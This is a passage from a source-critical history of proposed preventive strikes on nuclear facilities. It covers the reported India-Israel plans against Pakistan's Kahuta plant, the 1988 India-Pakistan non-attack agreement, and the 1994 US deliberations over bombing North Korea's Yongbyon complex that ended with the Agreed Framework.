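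India did not attack that autumn. The CIA's *Draft Memorandum to Holders of SNIE 31/32-81* (1982) records that the agencies met again on April 6, 1982, and saw no reason to change their forecast substantially.

### The reported joint plan with Israel

The Indian strategist Bharat Karnad (2020) writes in *Kill scientists, disrupt N-weapons programmes (augmented)* that, under a joint plan, Israeli aircraft were to attack Kahuta from Indian bases in early 1982, and that Prime Minister Indira Gandhi refused permission. He says he learned this from Aharon Yariv, an Israeli general, while reporting on the 1982 Lebanon war. In a reply to a reader, he added that preparations were well under way, with special munitions already stored at Jamnagar, an air base in western India. In his account, Israel wanted to attack because it feared Pakistan would share an "Islamic bomb" with hostile Arab states.

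Karnad's account is more credible because he heard about the plan close to the time, but it is still hearsay, and he does not explain how Yariv knew. Karnad is also not very skeptical of stories about secret operations. In the same post he accepts a claim that the CIA bombed the airliner in which Homi Bhabha, the founder of India's nuclear program, died in 1966. In April 1982 American intelligence saw no sign of a change in Indian plans, although it might have missed a small, secret operation.

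By the end of that year American officials were more worried. In November Secretary of State George Shultz mentioned the danger of Indian or Israeli action in a memorandum to President Reagan, according to the Wilson Center. In December the Washington Post reported, based on American intelligence, that Gandhi had seriously considered attacking Pakistan's nuclear plants. She had held back because she feared that Pakistan would do equal damage to India's.

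*Deception*, a 2007 book by the investigative journalists Adrian Levy and Catherine Scott-Clark, gives the fullest account of a joint plan. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn summarized it that October. According to the book, the strike plan was already advanced by February 1983, when Indian officers secretly traveled to Israel to buy electronic warfare equipment that could neutralize Kahuta's air defenses. India and Israel did not have full diplomatic relations at the time.

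That autumn in Vienna, Munir Ahmad Khan, the head of Pakistan's Atomic Energy Commission, warned Raja Ramanna, the director of the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre at Trombay, that Pakistan would attack Trombay if India attacked Kahuta. India suspended its plans. Israel then offered to carry out the raid itself, with jets taking off from Jamnagar and refueling at a base in northern India. According to Levy and Scott-Clark, Gandhi approved this operation in March 1984 but later canceled it, despite protests from military planners in both countries.

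The Trombay warning is plausible. Pakistan had received its first F-16s in January 1983, so it could at least have attempted the attack Khan threatened, and American analysts had predicted such a counterattack two years earlier. Gandhi's approval in March is harder to believe. Pakistan would have known that the Israeli jets came from India, so the threat that had just made her hesitate would have remained. Levy and Scott-Clark also claim that the plan brought the region within "a hair's breadth" of nuclear war. This is probably an exaggeration, because American technical analysts thought in July 1984 that Pakistan was still at least two years from producing enough fissile material.

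The story was in print well before 2007. Schneider's 1995 survey of such attacks included a section headed "India Thwarts Israeli Destruction of Pakistan's 'Islamic Bomb'". Karnad says he described the plan in 1982 and again in a later book. Later authors may have relied on earlier ones, so the number of accounts is not a good measure of the strength of the evidence.

### What Richard Barlow knew

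In November 2025, Richard Barlow, a former CIA officer, told the Indian news agency ANI that it was "a shame" that Gandhi had not approved the attack, because it would have "solved a lot of problems". Many newspapers treated this as confirmation. Business Today's *'Would've solved a lot of...'* (2025) said in its headline that Barlow "confirms" Gandhi blocked a strike. The article added operational details, including Israeli F-16s and F-15s and Indian Jaguars in support, but attributed none of them to Barlow.

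Barlow claimed much less. In an ANI interview carried in Lokmat Times' *Shame that Indira didn't approve it* (2025), he said he was out of government from 1982 to 1985 and thought the episode might have happened then. He had heard about it "at some point" but had not looked into it because the attack never took place. In Business Today's version, he also called it "just talk".

According to The Tribune's *My life was destroyed for exposing Pakistan's nuclear secrets* (2025), Barlow joined the CIA in 1985. After that, he could have learned first-hand what American intelligence knew about Pakistan's program, and he may have heard colleagues discuss the Indian plans. He was not in a position to see Gandhi's decisions or to read American reports on them as they came in. His interview is good evidence that people in American intelligence talked about a joint plan, but it does not establish whether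 she approved one.

Barlow also thought that Reagan would have been furious with Menachem Begin, the Israeli prime minister, for interfering with the Afghan war, but he did not say that Reagan or anyone else had warned Israel. Begin left office in October 1983, so the remark fits a plan from 1982 or 1983 better than one that Gandhi approved in March 1984.

### The scare of 1984

American analysts changed their minds during 1984 about how likely India was to attack Kahuta. In February the State Department's intelligence bureau still considered a strike unlikely. By the summer relations between India and Pakistan had worsened. Troops had clashed along the cease-fire line in Kashmir, and India had canceled talks on a nonaggression pact.

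In its monthly warning report for July, the CIA called an Indian strike "a near-term possibility". The Pakistani newspaper Business Recorder quotes the report as saying that parts of the Indian government apparently saw the Pakistani threat as "imminent". The analysts expected Pakistan to respond by attacking Indian nuclear facilities, and thought full-scale war would probably follow. Burr, who published the report, notes that it also contained a much less alarming estimate of when Pakistan would have enough material for a bomb. Indian leaders seem to have been more worried about Kahuta than American technical experts were.

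On September 13 CIA officials briefed the Senate Intelligence Committee, and the story leaked that evening. ABC News reported that senators were alarmed about a possible Indian attack. Two days later the New York Times, citing two members of the committee, reported that a sensitive source had told the CIA that some of Gandhi's senior aides had recommended attacking Kahuta that year. Officials apparently added that she had resisted the advice and that a strike was still unlikely. Other officials told the Washington Post that the ABC report was "alarmist", and a State Department spokesman denied that war was imminent. The articles survive in a CIA file, *Was this intelligence source silenced by media exposure?*, along with a column by Reed Irvine that accused the senators and journalists of destroying an intelligence operation.

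The accounts can now be compared on what Gandhi decided.

| Account | Kind of evidence | Date of the plan | Gandhi's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnad | Conversation with an Israeli general in 1982, published by Karnad | Early 1982 | Refused Israel the use of Indian bases |
| Washington Post | Newspaper report of December 1982, based on American intelligence | 1982 | Considered an attack and held back |
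| New York Times | Newspaper report of September 1984, based on a CIA briefing | 1984 | Apparently resisted her aides' advice |
| Levy and Scott-Clark | Book of 2007 | 1983–84 | Approved an attack, then canceled it |
| Barlow | Second-hand knowledge, recalled in 2025 | Possibly 1982–85 | Did not approve |

Only Levy and Scott-Clark say that Indira Gandhi approved an attack. They may be right, because the CIA's source could have missed a decision that she shared with very few people, and she could have approved the plan in March and resisted the same advice later. But both newspaper reports from the time say that she listened to proposals for an attack and did not accept them. It is fairly certain that India studied a strike and that some officials urged one. Israel probably offered to take part, although no released American document describes the offer.

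### Whether an American leak stopped the attack

According to one popular version, India would have bombed Kahuta if the United States had not revealed the plan. Asianet Newsable, an Indian news site, reports that the CIA learned of the operation in 1982 from a source inside the Indian government, that the news reached the press, and that India then abandoned the attack. It cites declassified CIA files as confirmation.

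The dates in those files do not fit. The briefing of the senators and the Times article about a sensitive source both date from September 1984. In April 1982 the American agencies still expected India to wait. The Washington Post reported on Indian plans in December 1982, but the article described a decision Gandhi had already made, so it cannot have caused that decision. There may have been an earlier leak. In 2017 Dawn described a CIA memo about a briefing of senators and a related ABC report on a possible Indian attack, and dated the memo to April 1981. If that date is correct, the leak came before the Indian air force had finished its study.

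Asianet also found no evidence in the files that India hunted for the informant, but the CIA file with Irvine's column contains newspaper reports of the hunt. The Hindustan Times reported that the American articles had prompted Indian counterintelligence to start watching the prime minister's aides. In January 1985 police arrested more than a dozen officials and businessmen for passing secrets to foreigners, and P. C. Alexander, the prime minister's principal secretary, resigned. France recalled its deputy military attaché. So the leak very probably did serious damage to someone's spying in Delhi, even if it did not stop an attack.

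Levy and Scott-Clark write that the CIA tipped off Zia and that the State Department warned India the United States would be "responsive" if it persisted. Reagan's letter to Zia of September 12, 1984 partly supports this account. According to The Express Tribune's *Ziaul Haq broke promise to US on uranium enrichment*, Reagan wrote that other countries in the region might use the nuclear issue as "a pretext for untoward action". But he mentioned no particular plan, and he was writing six months after Gandhi's reported approval. Pakistan already knew of the danger, too. It had been strengthening Kahuta's air defenses since at least 1980, and Khan had reportedly made his threat against Trombay the year before Reagan's letter.

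An earlier and more specific tip may still be secret. A warning to Delhi would also have suited American policy, since officials were considering an offer to Zia to help deter an Indian attack. In October the Wall Street Journal mentioned an exaggerated version of this idea, an American offer of a "nuclear umbrella" for Pakistan, which senior officials denied. A month later Pakistan's foreign secretary told visiting senators that Ambassador Hinton had mentioned such an umbrella. Hinton, who was in the room, denied it. Indian leaders could not be sure who was telling the truth, and this uncertainty may have discouraged them from attacking even if Washington had promised nothing.

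At most, leaks about the plans gave Gandhi another reason to reject advice that she had apparently already resisted. The best argument that they mattered comes from a CIA assessment written shortly after Sikh bodyguards assassinated her on October 31. According to India TV, the analysts considered "surprise and speed" critical to a successful raid, and publicity made surprise harder to achieve. But they also judged that Pakistan's poor communications and command system would leave it unable to "blunt a massed Indian airstrike", as Zee News reports. They evidently thought that India could still attack Kahuta successfully two months after the leak.

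### Why India held back

The best-supported explanation for India's decision not to bomb Kahuta is its fear that Pakistan would retaliate against Trombay. American analysts described this fear in 1981, the Washington Post reported it in 1982, and the CIA again predicted a Pakistani counterattack in 1984. The Trombay nuclear center is on the edge of Bombay, one of the world's largest cities, and bombs could have scattered used fuel from its reactors and reprocessing plant over the city.

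Kahuta posed much less of a radiation danger than Trombay. Uranium is only weakly radioactive before it goes into a reactor, and the American analysts did not expect bombing the plant to release dangerous radioactive material. They did not discuss the uranium hexafluoride gas, which is chemically toxic. An exchange of raids on the two sites could have hurt India more, even though India had the stronger air force. In February 1984 the State Department's analysts listed "deadly radiation poisoning" among the chief risks of an attack on Pakistan's nuclear installations. This seems to contradict the assessment of Kahuta, but the warning makes more sense for the reprocessing plants, or for Trombay after a Pakistani reprisal.

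The Indian air force had feared a general war from the start, though India would probably have won one. The American analysts thought that Pakistan would need outside help to avoid defeat, and that the United States would then have to choose between intervening and watching a partner lose. China might have joined the war on Pakistan's side, Muslim oil producers might have stopped selling to India, and the Soviet Union might have taken the opportunity to strike Afghan rebel camps inside Pakistan. Even a war that India won could easily have done it more harm than a Pakistani bomb that it expected to deter.

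Pakistan's air defenses were probably a smaller obstacle, though experts disagreed about them. In June 1981 the State Department's intelligence bureau thought India would find it difficult to destroy the "well-defended" facilities. *Pakistan reactor was bomb target*, a 1987 newspaper report, quoted analysts who thought that the Indian air force could not bomb accurately enough to be sure of destroying Kahuta, but that Israel's could. According to the report, Israel had satellite photographs of the plant from its spy Jonathan Pollard, an American naval analyst. But Pollard did not begin passing documents to Israel until mid-1984, too late to help with the operation that Gandhi reportedly approved in March.

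The CIA was more confident in India's air force, but it was thinking of a massed attack. India could make up for poor accuracy and lost surprise by sending more aircraft, but a larger raid would have looked more like the start of a war. A small, precise raid depended most on surprise but was easier to present as a limited action, which is presumably why Israeli pilots and jamming equipment were attractive.

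India could build its own nuclear weapons instead of attacking. The CIA's analysts thought Gandhi's attitude toward this option would be critical. If she absolutely opposed an Indian arsenal, she would probably destroy Pakistan's plants before they had produced a large stockpile. If she was already considering an arsenal because of China, an attack would be less attractive, since she could rely on deterrence and put off the decision until Pakistan was close to having usable weapons. They thought India would probably choose this second course in the end, and it did.

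### The agreement of 1988

Both governments now had reason to promise not to attack each other's nuclear plants. Zia and Rajiv Gandhi, who had succeeded his mother as prime minister, reached an oral understanding in Delhi in December 1985. Calls in India for an attack continued. Karnad recalls writing a newspaper column in the summer of 1987 arguing that India had about six months left to strike.

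India and Pakistan signed a formal agreement on December 31, 1988, when Rajiv Gandhi met Pakistan's new prime minister, Benazir Bhutto, in Islamabad. Each country promised not to attack the other's nuclear installations, or to encourage or take part in an attack, directly or indirectly. The ban on encouraging or taking part in an attack also rules out an arrangement like the one Karnad describes, in which a third country would bomb Kahuta from Indian bases. The agreement covers reactors, enrichment and reprocessing plants, fuel factories, and places that store significant amounts of radioactive material.

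The agreement between India and Pakistan not to attack each other's nuclear installations came into force in January 1991. Every January 1 since 1992, the two governments have exchanged lists of their installations with the latitude and longitude of each. They do not have to explain what a site does or let anyone inspect it. Each country reportedly left an enrichment plant off its first list. The lists are therefore poor evidence of how large either program is, but a government that does not want a plant attacked has an incentive to list it.

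The agreement was possible because each country had valuable plants within reach of the other's aircraft and neither could be sure of defending them. If India had been able to bomb Kahuta without endangering Trombay, it would have had much less to gain from the promise. The agreement also required little of either country, since neither had to limit its nuclear program and India gave up an attack it had already decided against several times. Pakistan benefited more, because a single raid on Kahuta could have set its whole program back by years. The two governments kept exchanging the lists after the 1999 fighting in the Kargil district of Kashmir and during the long military standoff of 2001 and 2002.

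## North Korea, 1994: a strike on Yongbyon and the war expected to follow

India held back from bombing Kahuta partly because Pakistan could retaliate against Trombay. The United States faced a worse threat of retaliation in 1994, when it considered striking North Korea's nuclear complex at Yongbyon. American aircraft and missiles could almost certainly destroy the complex, but Seoul, an allied capital of more than ten million people, lay about thirty miles from the border, within range of North Korean artillery.

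The first Bush administration had already debated using force in the early 1990s and chose to negotiate, although it suspected that North Korea was bargaining in bad faith. According to the National Security Archive (2017), even Dick Cheney, then the defense secretary, rejected an attack. Bill Clinton's administration held two rounds of talks with Pyongyang in 1993 and was preparing for a third when North Korea began to remove the fuel from its reactor.

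### The fuel rods

As a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, North Korea had promised not to build nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA inspections. In 1992 the inspectors found signs that it had separated more plutonium than it admitted, probably from fuel it had taken out of the Yongbyon reactor in 1989. In March 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty, then put its withdrawal on hold while it talked to the Americans. American intelligence agencies thought it might already have enough plutonium for one or two bombs.

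The fuel in the reactor could have helped settle the question, because a rod's composition changes with its time in a running reactor. By measuring selected rods and noting where in the core they came from, inspectors could have learned whether the fuel was the original load or a replacement from 1989. If it was a replacement, North Korea had removed a whole core and not accounted for its plutonium. The IAEA therefore wanted to choose some rods and keep them apart as they came out.

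On May 14, 1994, North Korea began unloading fuel from the reactor without the inspectors, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Defusing North Korea's Nuclear Threat*. A collection of Pentagon papers that opens with the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy's *Discussion Paper for SSK, 5 May 1994* (1994) covers the crisis almost day by day. By May 19 the IAEA had verified the unloading, and newspapers were quoting Defense Secretary William Perry on a near-term crisis. On June 2 the agency reported to the United Nations, and Perry later summarized the finding as a serious loss of the agency's ability to reconstruct the reactor's history.

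Perry told the Senate that North Korea had no technical need to unload the fuel when it did. The North Koreans replied that the unloading was more than six months overdue and that scientists could still examine the rods. The fuel may have needed replacing, but this does not explain why they would not let inspectors set some of it aside.

The greater concern was future weapons, because the roughly 8,000 rods contained enough plutonium for five or six bombs. They would have to cool for several months before North Korea could reprocess them, so Washington had until around autumn to find a way to prevent it.

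### The strike plan

Perry had a plan for destroying the complex before then. It called for cruise missiles and F-117 stealth aircraft, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Former Defense Secretary William Perry on why we didn’t go to war*. The fullest description comes from Ashton Carter, an assistant secretary of defense in 1994, in FRONTLINE's 2003 interview *Ashton Carter*. He said that planners had studied each building at Yongbyon and worked out where a precision weapon had to land to destroy it. He named the reactor, the fuel factory, the reprocessing plant and the reactors still under construction.

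The planners' main technical worry was fallout. The reactor used graphite to slow the neutrons, as Chernobyl did, and graphite can burn. A fire in a fueled core could have carried radioactive material downwind. Ashton Carter said the planners were "very confident" that they could destroy the reactor without this happening, and Perry agreed. Neither explained the calculation, but part of the reason is probably that Yongbyon's reactor had a thermal power of 25 megawatts, less than a hundredth of Chernobyl's, and was shut down for unloading. An idle reprocessing plant would also release much less than one with dissolved fuel in its tanks.

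Ashton Carter also said the strike would "entomb the plutonium", meaning it would bury the fuel under the wrecked reactor. The Pentagon papers show that North Korea was unloading the reactor by mid-May, though Carter remembered it as still preparing to remove the rods in June. On June 17 Perry told the Senate that North Korea had discharged the fuel. By then most or all of the plutonium was in a cooling pond, where bombing the reactor would not have buried it.

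The table compares what a strike on each target would have achieved before and after the unloading. The entries are inferences from how the plants worked.

| Target | With the fuel in the reactor | With the fuel in the pond |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor | Buries plutonium for five or six bombs and stops production, with the highest risk of fallout | Stops production, but the existing plutonium survives |
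| Reprocessing plant | Prevents North Korea from extracting plutonium until it rebuilds | Same, and now the most urgent target |
| Fuel factory | Slows the production of new fuel | Same |
| Unfinished reactors | Prevents a much larger output in later years | Same |
| Cooling pond (not among the targets Ashton Carter named) | Little effect | Might bury the rods, or scatter them |

Once the rods had cooled, North Korea could also have moved them. They weighed about fifty tons and needed heavy shielding, so moving them would have been slow and perhaps visible to satellites. But rods hidden in a tunnel would have been much harder to hit than the pond, and North Korea could have built a new reprocessing plant underground. An attack on the existing plant would then have delayed the bombs by however long the new plant took to build.

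Officials expected a strike to do no more than delay the program. Ashton Carter described the aim as setting it back "many years". Robert Gallucci, the chief American negotiator, later said that nobody had expected a strike to end it. The Americans also did not know whether North Korea had separated plutonium after 1989 or, if it had, where the plutonium was. If North Korea already had enough for a bomb, an attack on Yongbyon could not have prevented it from building its first.

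### The war that might follow

The best-known estimate of a war's casualties and financial cost comes from the journalist Don Oberdorfer's history *The Two Koreas*. In mid-May Perry and General John Shalikashvili, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, brought senior commanders to the Pentagon to review the war plan, and they briefed Clinton on the results on May 19. They expected 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in the first ninety days, and a total financial cost of more than $61 billion.

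These figures are for a full war beginning with a North Korean invasion of the South, not for the strike itself. They cover soldiers killed or wounded but leave out civilians and North Koreans. Oberdorfer gives the totals without the calculations behind them, so it is hard to tell how much they depended on factors such as the amount of warning. Perry thought that sending reinforcements beforehand could "dramatically reduce" the losses.

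Other estimates measured different things. According to Oberdorfer, General Gary Luck, who commanded the American forces in Korea, thought a full-scale war might kill as many as a million people, including 80,000 to 100,000 Americans. Ashton Carter remembered that "many, many tens of thousands of deaths" were expected among soldiers and civilians on all sides. All of them expected to win, and Carter thought it would take a few weeks to destroy North Korea's armed forces, and then its government.

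In FRONTLINE's *William Perry*, another interview from 2003, Perry thought it "quite likely" that North Korea would respond to a strike with some military action, "possibly even an invasion of South Korea". A more limited response, such as shelling Seoul for a day, could have killed thousands without leading to the war described in the estimates. Ashton Carter said only that nobody could assure the president that North Korea would not "irrationally" attack. Neither man gave a probability of war, and the released papers don't contain one.

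The two military figures add up to 542,000 casualties, so even a one-in-ten chance of the full war would mean about 54,000 expected casualties, not counting civilians.

Ashton Carter nevertheless thought the risk worth running. He proposed warning North Korea before the raid that attacking the South in revenge would bring the end of the regime. North Korea's leaders would then have to accept the loss of a nuclear complex or risk losing power. The argument is reasonable if they cared most about their own survival and believed that the Americans would attack only Yongbyon. But the warning might have convinced them that a larger attack was coming and that they should strike first.

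He believed that a North Korean bomb would be a disaster for American security. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so the material would outlast the regime and might end up with whoever came after it. North Korea could also sell it, and he did not believe that anyone could stop such a small piece of metal from being smuggled out of the country. He made these points in 2003 with al-Qaeda in mind, so they may have weighed less with him in 1994. At the time, Perry worried that a nuclear-armed North Korea would be harder to deter and war therefore more likely.

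This case for a strike depends on three quantities: the chance *p* that it starts a full conventional war, the amount *q* by which it lowers the chance of a later nuclear war, and the number of times *k* by which the nuclear war would be worse. Counting only the losses from these wars, a strike is worthwhile if *p* is smaller than *q* × *k*. If *p* is one half and *k* is ten, the strike would have to lower the chance of nuclear war by more than five percentage points. Because North Korea could rebuild, most of that reduction would have to come before it did so, unless the United States was willing to bomb again.

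### South Korea's objections

Most of the people who would have died in such a war lived in South Korea. Perry met the country's defense minister, Rhee Byong Tae, in Seoul in April 1994. "If there is another war, the country will be totally wiped out," Rhee told him, according to the American record published by the National Security Archive. Rhee recalled the two million casualties of the Korean War and said a new war would be a hundred times worse.

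The released parts of the record do not mention a strike, and Rhee was not objecting to one. He agreed with Perry that the allies should strengthen their forces and use sanctions if necessary. Perry promised that the United States would not start a war, and said it should not invite one by being weak. He meant that the United States would not attack North Korea first, but a raid on Yongbyon would have been a first attack. He could have kept his promise only by treating the raid as something less than war, and he thought North Korea would probably disagree.

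The South Korean government also wanted to keep the North under pressure. *VOA Note #23* (2008), an account by the former American diplomat C. Kenneth Quinones, blames "considerable pressure from Seoul" for Washington's turn from compromise to coercion that spring. But Seoul did not want to fight, and it wanted a part in any negotiations. This limited Washington's options, because sanctions might start the war Seoul feared and talks might exclude South Korea.

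President Kim Young Sam later claimed to have prevented the attack. In his account, he learned in June that the Americans were about to evacuate their civilians and took this as a sign that they were going to bomb Yongbyon. He said he then telephoned Clinton and told him that South Korea would not send a single soldier into such a war. Former American officials dispute that this call took place.

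The evacuation is the most believable part of his story. A Pentagon memo of June 23 estimates that about 83,000 people might have to leave, most of them from Seoul, and mentions a group working on the problem. But preparing an evacuation was also a sensible precaution against a North Korean attack, so it does not show that Washington was about to strike.

Clinton and Kim did speak that month. The Public Papers of the Presidents' *Statement by the Press Secretary on the President's Telephone Conversations With President* (1994) announces a call on June 3, while Kim was in Moscow, about the situation in North Korea. They spoke again on June 22, after the danger had passed. The Clinton Presidential Library (2026) posted a record of the second call in April 2026. Clinton invited Kim to call at any time of day or night, and Kim said that no other issue was as important. Neither mentioned an earlier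 quarrel, but this does not disprove Kim's story, since they were celebrating a success and had no reason to bring one up.

Kim Young-sam probably did not stop an attack, whatever he said on the telephone, because there is no good evidence that Clinton had decided on one. His opposition would still have mattered if Clinton had been considering a strike, because American and South Korean troops served under a joint command and their war plan depended on both. Ashton Carter argued in 2003 that a strike was unrealistic until the United States had tried diplomacy and could show the South Koreans that it had failed.

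### Sanctions and reinforcements

The administration's policy in early June was to seek sanctions from the Security Council. Press guidance of June 14 describes a step-by-step approach that would punish North Korea for what it had done and keep further penalties in reserve. American diplomats were to start circulating a draft resolution within a day or so. They did not know how China would vote, but it had not threatened a veto.

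North Korea had announced it would treat sanctions as an act of war, and in March one of its negotiators had threatened to turn Seoul into a "sea of fire". The press guidance dismissed such threats as nothing new. On June 13 North Korea withdrew from the IAEA, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Fixing Jimmy Carter's Mistakes*, and threatened to expel the two remaining inspectors. Inspectors stayed at Yongbyon throughout June, although Perry said in 2003 that North Korea had expelled them before the crisis came to a head.

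On June 15, two former officials, Brent Scowcroft and Arnold Kanter, argued in the Washington Post that the United States should destroy North Korea's capacity to reprocess unless it allowed continuous inspections to prove that it was not reprocessing. Scowcroft had been the first President Bush's national security adviser and Kanter an under secretary of state. Their choice of target fitted the situation after the unloading, because North Korea could not use the plutonium until it had separated it from the rods. The White House did not treat them as extremists; a Pentagon memo lists Kanter among the outside experts for a White House discussion on June 20.

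Perry wanted more troops in Korea before the sanctions vote. On June 16 he and Shalikashvili presented three options to Clinton and his advisers. According to Oberdorfer, the smallest would have sent about 2,000 people to prepare for larger forces. The middle one would have added more than 10,000 troops to the 37,000 already there, along with F-117s, long-range bombers and another aircraft carrier. The largest would have added tens of thousands of troops.

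The reinforcements were meant to deter an attack and reduce casualties if one came, but they could also have provoked one. North Korea had watched the United States assemble an army in Saudi Arabia for months before attacking Iraq in 1991. Oberdorfer reports that a North Korean officer told an American officer that North Korea would not allow such a buildup. Perry's planners also intended to use the F-117s against Yongbyon, so North Korean generals could reasonably have taken the planes' arrival as preparation for a raid and attacked first. Perry told the Senate the next day that the Pentagon had weighed each earlier reinforcement against the danger of provoking the North into "precipitate action".

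### Jimmy Carter in Pyongyang

Clinton had not yet chosen among the options when former president Jimmy Carter telephoned from North Korea. His own account is in papers that the Clinton Presidential Library (2026) posted in April 2026. Stamps on the papers suggest that archivists declassified them in 2018.

Jimmy Carter had called Clinton in early June to say how worried he was. Gallucci briefed Carter at his home in Georgia on June 5. The North Koreans then renewed an old invitation to Pyongyang, and Vice President Al Gore told Carter that Clinton approved of the trip. Carter went as a private citizen, without instructions. On the way he saw General Luck in Seoul, who expected a new war to do far more damage than the one in the 1950s.

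Jimmy Carter's first meeting in Pyongyang, with the foreign minister, went badly. He concluded that the North Koreans hardly cared about the economic effect of sanctions, because they had almost no trade with the United States and its allies, but that they could not accept the insult to Kim Il Sung, whom they treated almost as a god. He thought it "quite likely" that they would go to war over it. He woke at three the next morning and decided to send an aide, Marion Creekmore, to the border with a secure message asking Clinton to authorize a new round of talks. Creekmore was to hold the message until Carter had seen Kim Il Sung.

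Creekmore never had to send it. At the meeting on June 16, Kim agreed to freeze the nuclear program during talks with the United States and to leave the inspectors in place. His officials had apparently not told him much about the plan to expel the inspectors. In return, he asked for American support for obtaining light-water reactors and a guarantee that the United States would not attack his country with nuclear weapons.

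Jimmy Carter reported this to Gallucci by telephone that evening, morning in Washington, and added that he was about to give CNN an interview. Perry was in the middle of his briefing, and the discussion turned from troops to the offer. Anthony Lake, the national security adviser, called Carter back and asked for three hours to consult other governments. At 5:30 a.m. Korean time, they went over Washington's proposed statement. Clinton told reporters that North Korea "may have offered new steps" (*Remarks and an Exchange With Reporters on North Korea*, 1994).

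The White House wanted the freeze defined precisely. North Korea would have to leave the spent fuel alone, admit the inspectors, and put no new fuel in the reactor. The last condition went beyond the treaty, which allowed members to run reactors under inspection. The next day Jimmy Carter told Kim, with CNN nearby, that the effort to impose sanctions would stop or be suspended, which was not yet American policy. In Washington a senator put a series of critical newspaper articles into the Congressional Record (1994), including a New York Times article headlined "Clinton Retreating From a Showdown".

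Lake told Clinton on June 18 that much of what the North Koreans had said during Jimmy Carter's trip was not new, though the freeze might be. An early draft of his memo included a complaint that the press was using Carter's remarks to make the administration look incoherent, but the version Clinton saw did not. On June 22 Kang Sok Ju, the chief North Korean negotiator, wrote to Gallucci confirming the freeze on the terms Washington wanted. Clinton agreed to new talks and suspended the push for sanctions.

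Perry credits the threat of force with making diplomacy work. Jimmy Carter thought the threat of sanctions had nearly caused a war, and wrote to Clinton that only a direct approach to Kim could have ended the impasse. Both may be partly right, because Kim was under pressure when he received the offer of talks. Kang told Carter that the North Korean government had already decided to expel the inspectors by the time Carter arrived. If that was true, the visit probably came just in time, but Kang had an interest in making his side's concession look large.

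### Whether Clinton was offered the strike

Perry says he looked at the strike plan and "set it off to the side" while he tried everything else, but that he never rejected it. The Los Angeles Times describes the decision not to go ahead as Perry's own. Neither account says he recommended the attack to the president, and the three options he was presenting on June 16 were all plans for reinforcement.

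The surviving papers are consistent with this. *Principals' Committee Meeting on North Korea* (Poneman, 1994), a National Security Council staff file, records the conclusions Clinton's principal advisers reached on May 20. They agreed to offer a third round of talks on June 1 if the unloading left the IAEA a chance to study the fuel, and they asked for more work on sanctions. The May 27 agenda again covered talks and sanctions. Perry's briefing papers for June 16 included a letter on military readiness, the draft resolution and North Korea's withdrawal from the IAEA.

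But censors have removed large parts of these files. A State Department paper prepared for the May meeting has a section headed "What Happens If the Talks fail?" that is entirely blacked out. Most of Perry's memo for June 16 is missing too. An attack plan is the kind of thing officials would discuss aloud or keep in a separate file, so its absence from the released pages is only moderate evidence.

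Clinton did know about the plan, at least by the time he left office. In a speech in December 2002 he said that his administration had drawn up plans to attack the North Korean reactors and had told Pyongyang that it would attack unless the program ended. The papers from June 1994 do not support his claim about the warning. In them the administration threatens sanctions, and a list of themes for June 14 includes a promise that the United States "will not provoke an attack from the North". Clinton may have been remembering a private warning, or making his policy sound tougher than it had been.

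Clinton's advisers most likely told him about the option of striking Yongbyon but never formally asked him to approve or reject it. President Lyndon Johnson, by contrast, had approved an explicit decision against an unprovoked attack on China in 1964. If Jimmy Carter had not called, Clinton would next have decided on troops and sanctions. He would have had to consider the strike seriously only if North Korea had then started reprocessing the rods, which was still some months away.

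### The Agreed Framework

The new talks opened in Geneva on July 8 and lasted one day before North Korea announced Kim Il Sung's death. His son, Kim Jong Il, took over. The negotiators resumed talks in August and signed the Agreed Framework on October 21. In *Remarks on the Nuclear Agreement With North Korea* (1994), Clinton called it good for the safety of the entire world.

The two sides had little trust in each other, so they arranged their obligations in stages.

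| Stage | North Korea | The United States and its partners |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | Freeze the reactor and the reprocessing plant, stop building larger reactors, store the spent fuel safely, and admit inspectors to monitor the freeze | Supply heavy fuel oil, rising to 500,000 tons a year; give assurances against the threat or use of nuclear weapons; begin easing trade restrictions |
| Before the key nuclear parts of the first new reactor arrive | Comply fully with IAEA inspections and account for past plutonium production | Complete a significant part of the new reactor project |
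| By the end of the project | Give up the spent fuel and dismantle the old plants | Finish two light-water reactors with a total output of about 2,000 megawatts |

The two governments also agreed to open liaison offices and move toward normal diplomatic relations. North Korea was to remain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty and resume talks with the South.

Light-water reactors also produce plutonium, but they suited the Americans better than graphite ones. They run on enriched uranium, which North Korea would have had to import, so suppliers could cut off the fuel. The graphite reactor at Yongbyon ran on natural uranium from North Korean mines, and its plutonium was easier to use in weapons.

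South Korea and Japan were to pay for most of the construction of the reactors, with Seoul's share at about $3 billion. Kim Young Sam had wanted North Korea to fully open its nuclear program before receiving anything so valuable. On October 14 Clinton assured him by telephone that the terms did not depend on trust, because North Korea had to take each step before the reactor project moved forward. But Kim told Clinton that the agreement had caused the worst crisis of his presidency and that he did not believe North Korea would carry it out.

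Perry defended the agreement because he had gone through the war plan and knew the alternative. Critics in Congress called it appeasement. Richard Perle, a former Pentagon official, said in FRONTLINE's *Examining the Lessons of the 1994 U.S.-North Korea Deal* that the United States had submitted to blackmail and that a precision strike had been an option in 1994. He admitted that he had not studied how such a strike would have worked.

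The agreement dealt with the 8,000 rods at least as well as a strike could have. American specialists went to Yongbyon to seal them in canisters, and inspectors watched over them until the agreement collapsed at the end of 2002. North Korea did not have to account for its plutonium from before 1994 until the new reactor was well advanced, which was likely to take years, but bombing Yongbyon would not have revealed where that plutonium was either.

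## How the three programs grew after they were left alone

*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimates that China had about 620 nuclear warheads in January 2026, Pakistan about 170 and North Korea around 60. Together they had about 850, nearly nine percent of all warheads in military stockpiles. The arsenals grew very unevenly. China kept its force small for half a century but has more than doubled it since 2019. Pakistan probably had enough material for a bomb more than a decade before it tested one. North Korea stopped making plutonium for eight years and then started again.

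### China's hydrogen bomb

China tested a hydrogen bomb thirty-two months after its first atomic bomb, a step that had taken the United States more than seven years. In October 1966 it fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead across its own territory. On June 17, 1967, a Chinese bomber dropped the hydrogen bomb, which uses a fission explosion to ignite nuclear fusion. It yielded about 3.3 megatons, some 150 times as much as the 1964 test. The Lanzhou plant supplied the enriched uranium, and China did not test a bomb containing plutonium until December 1968.

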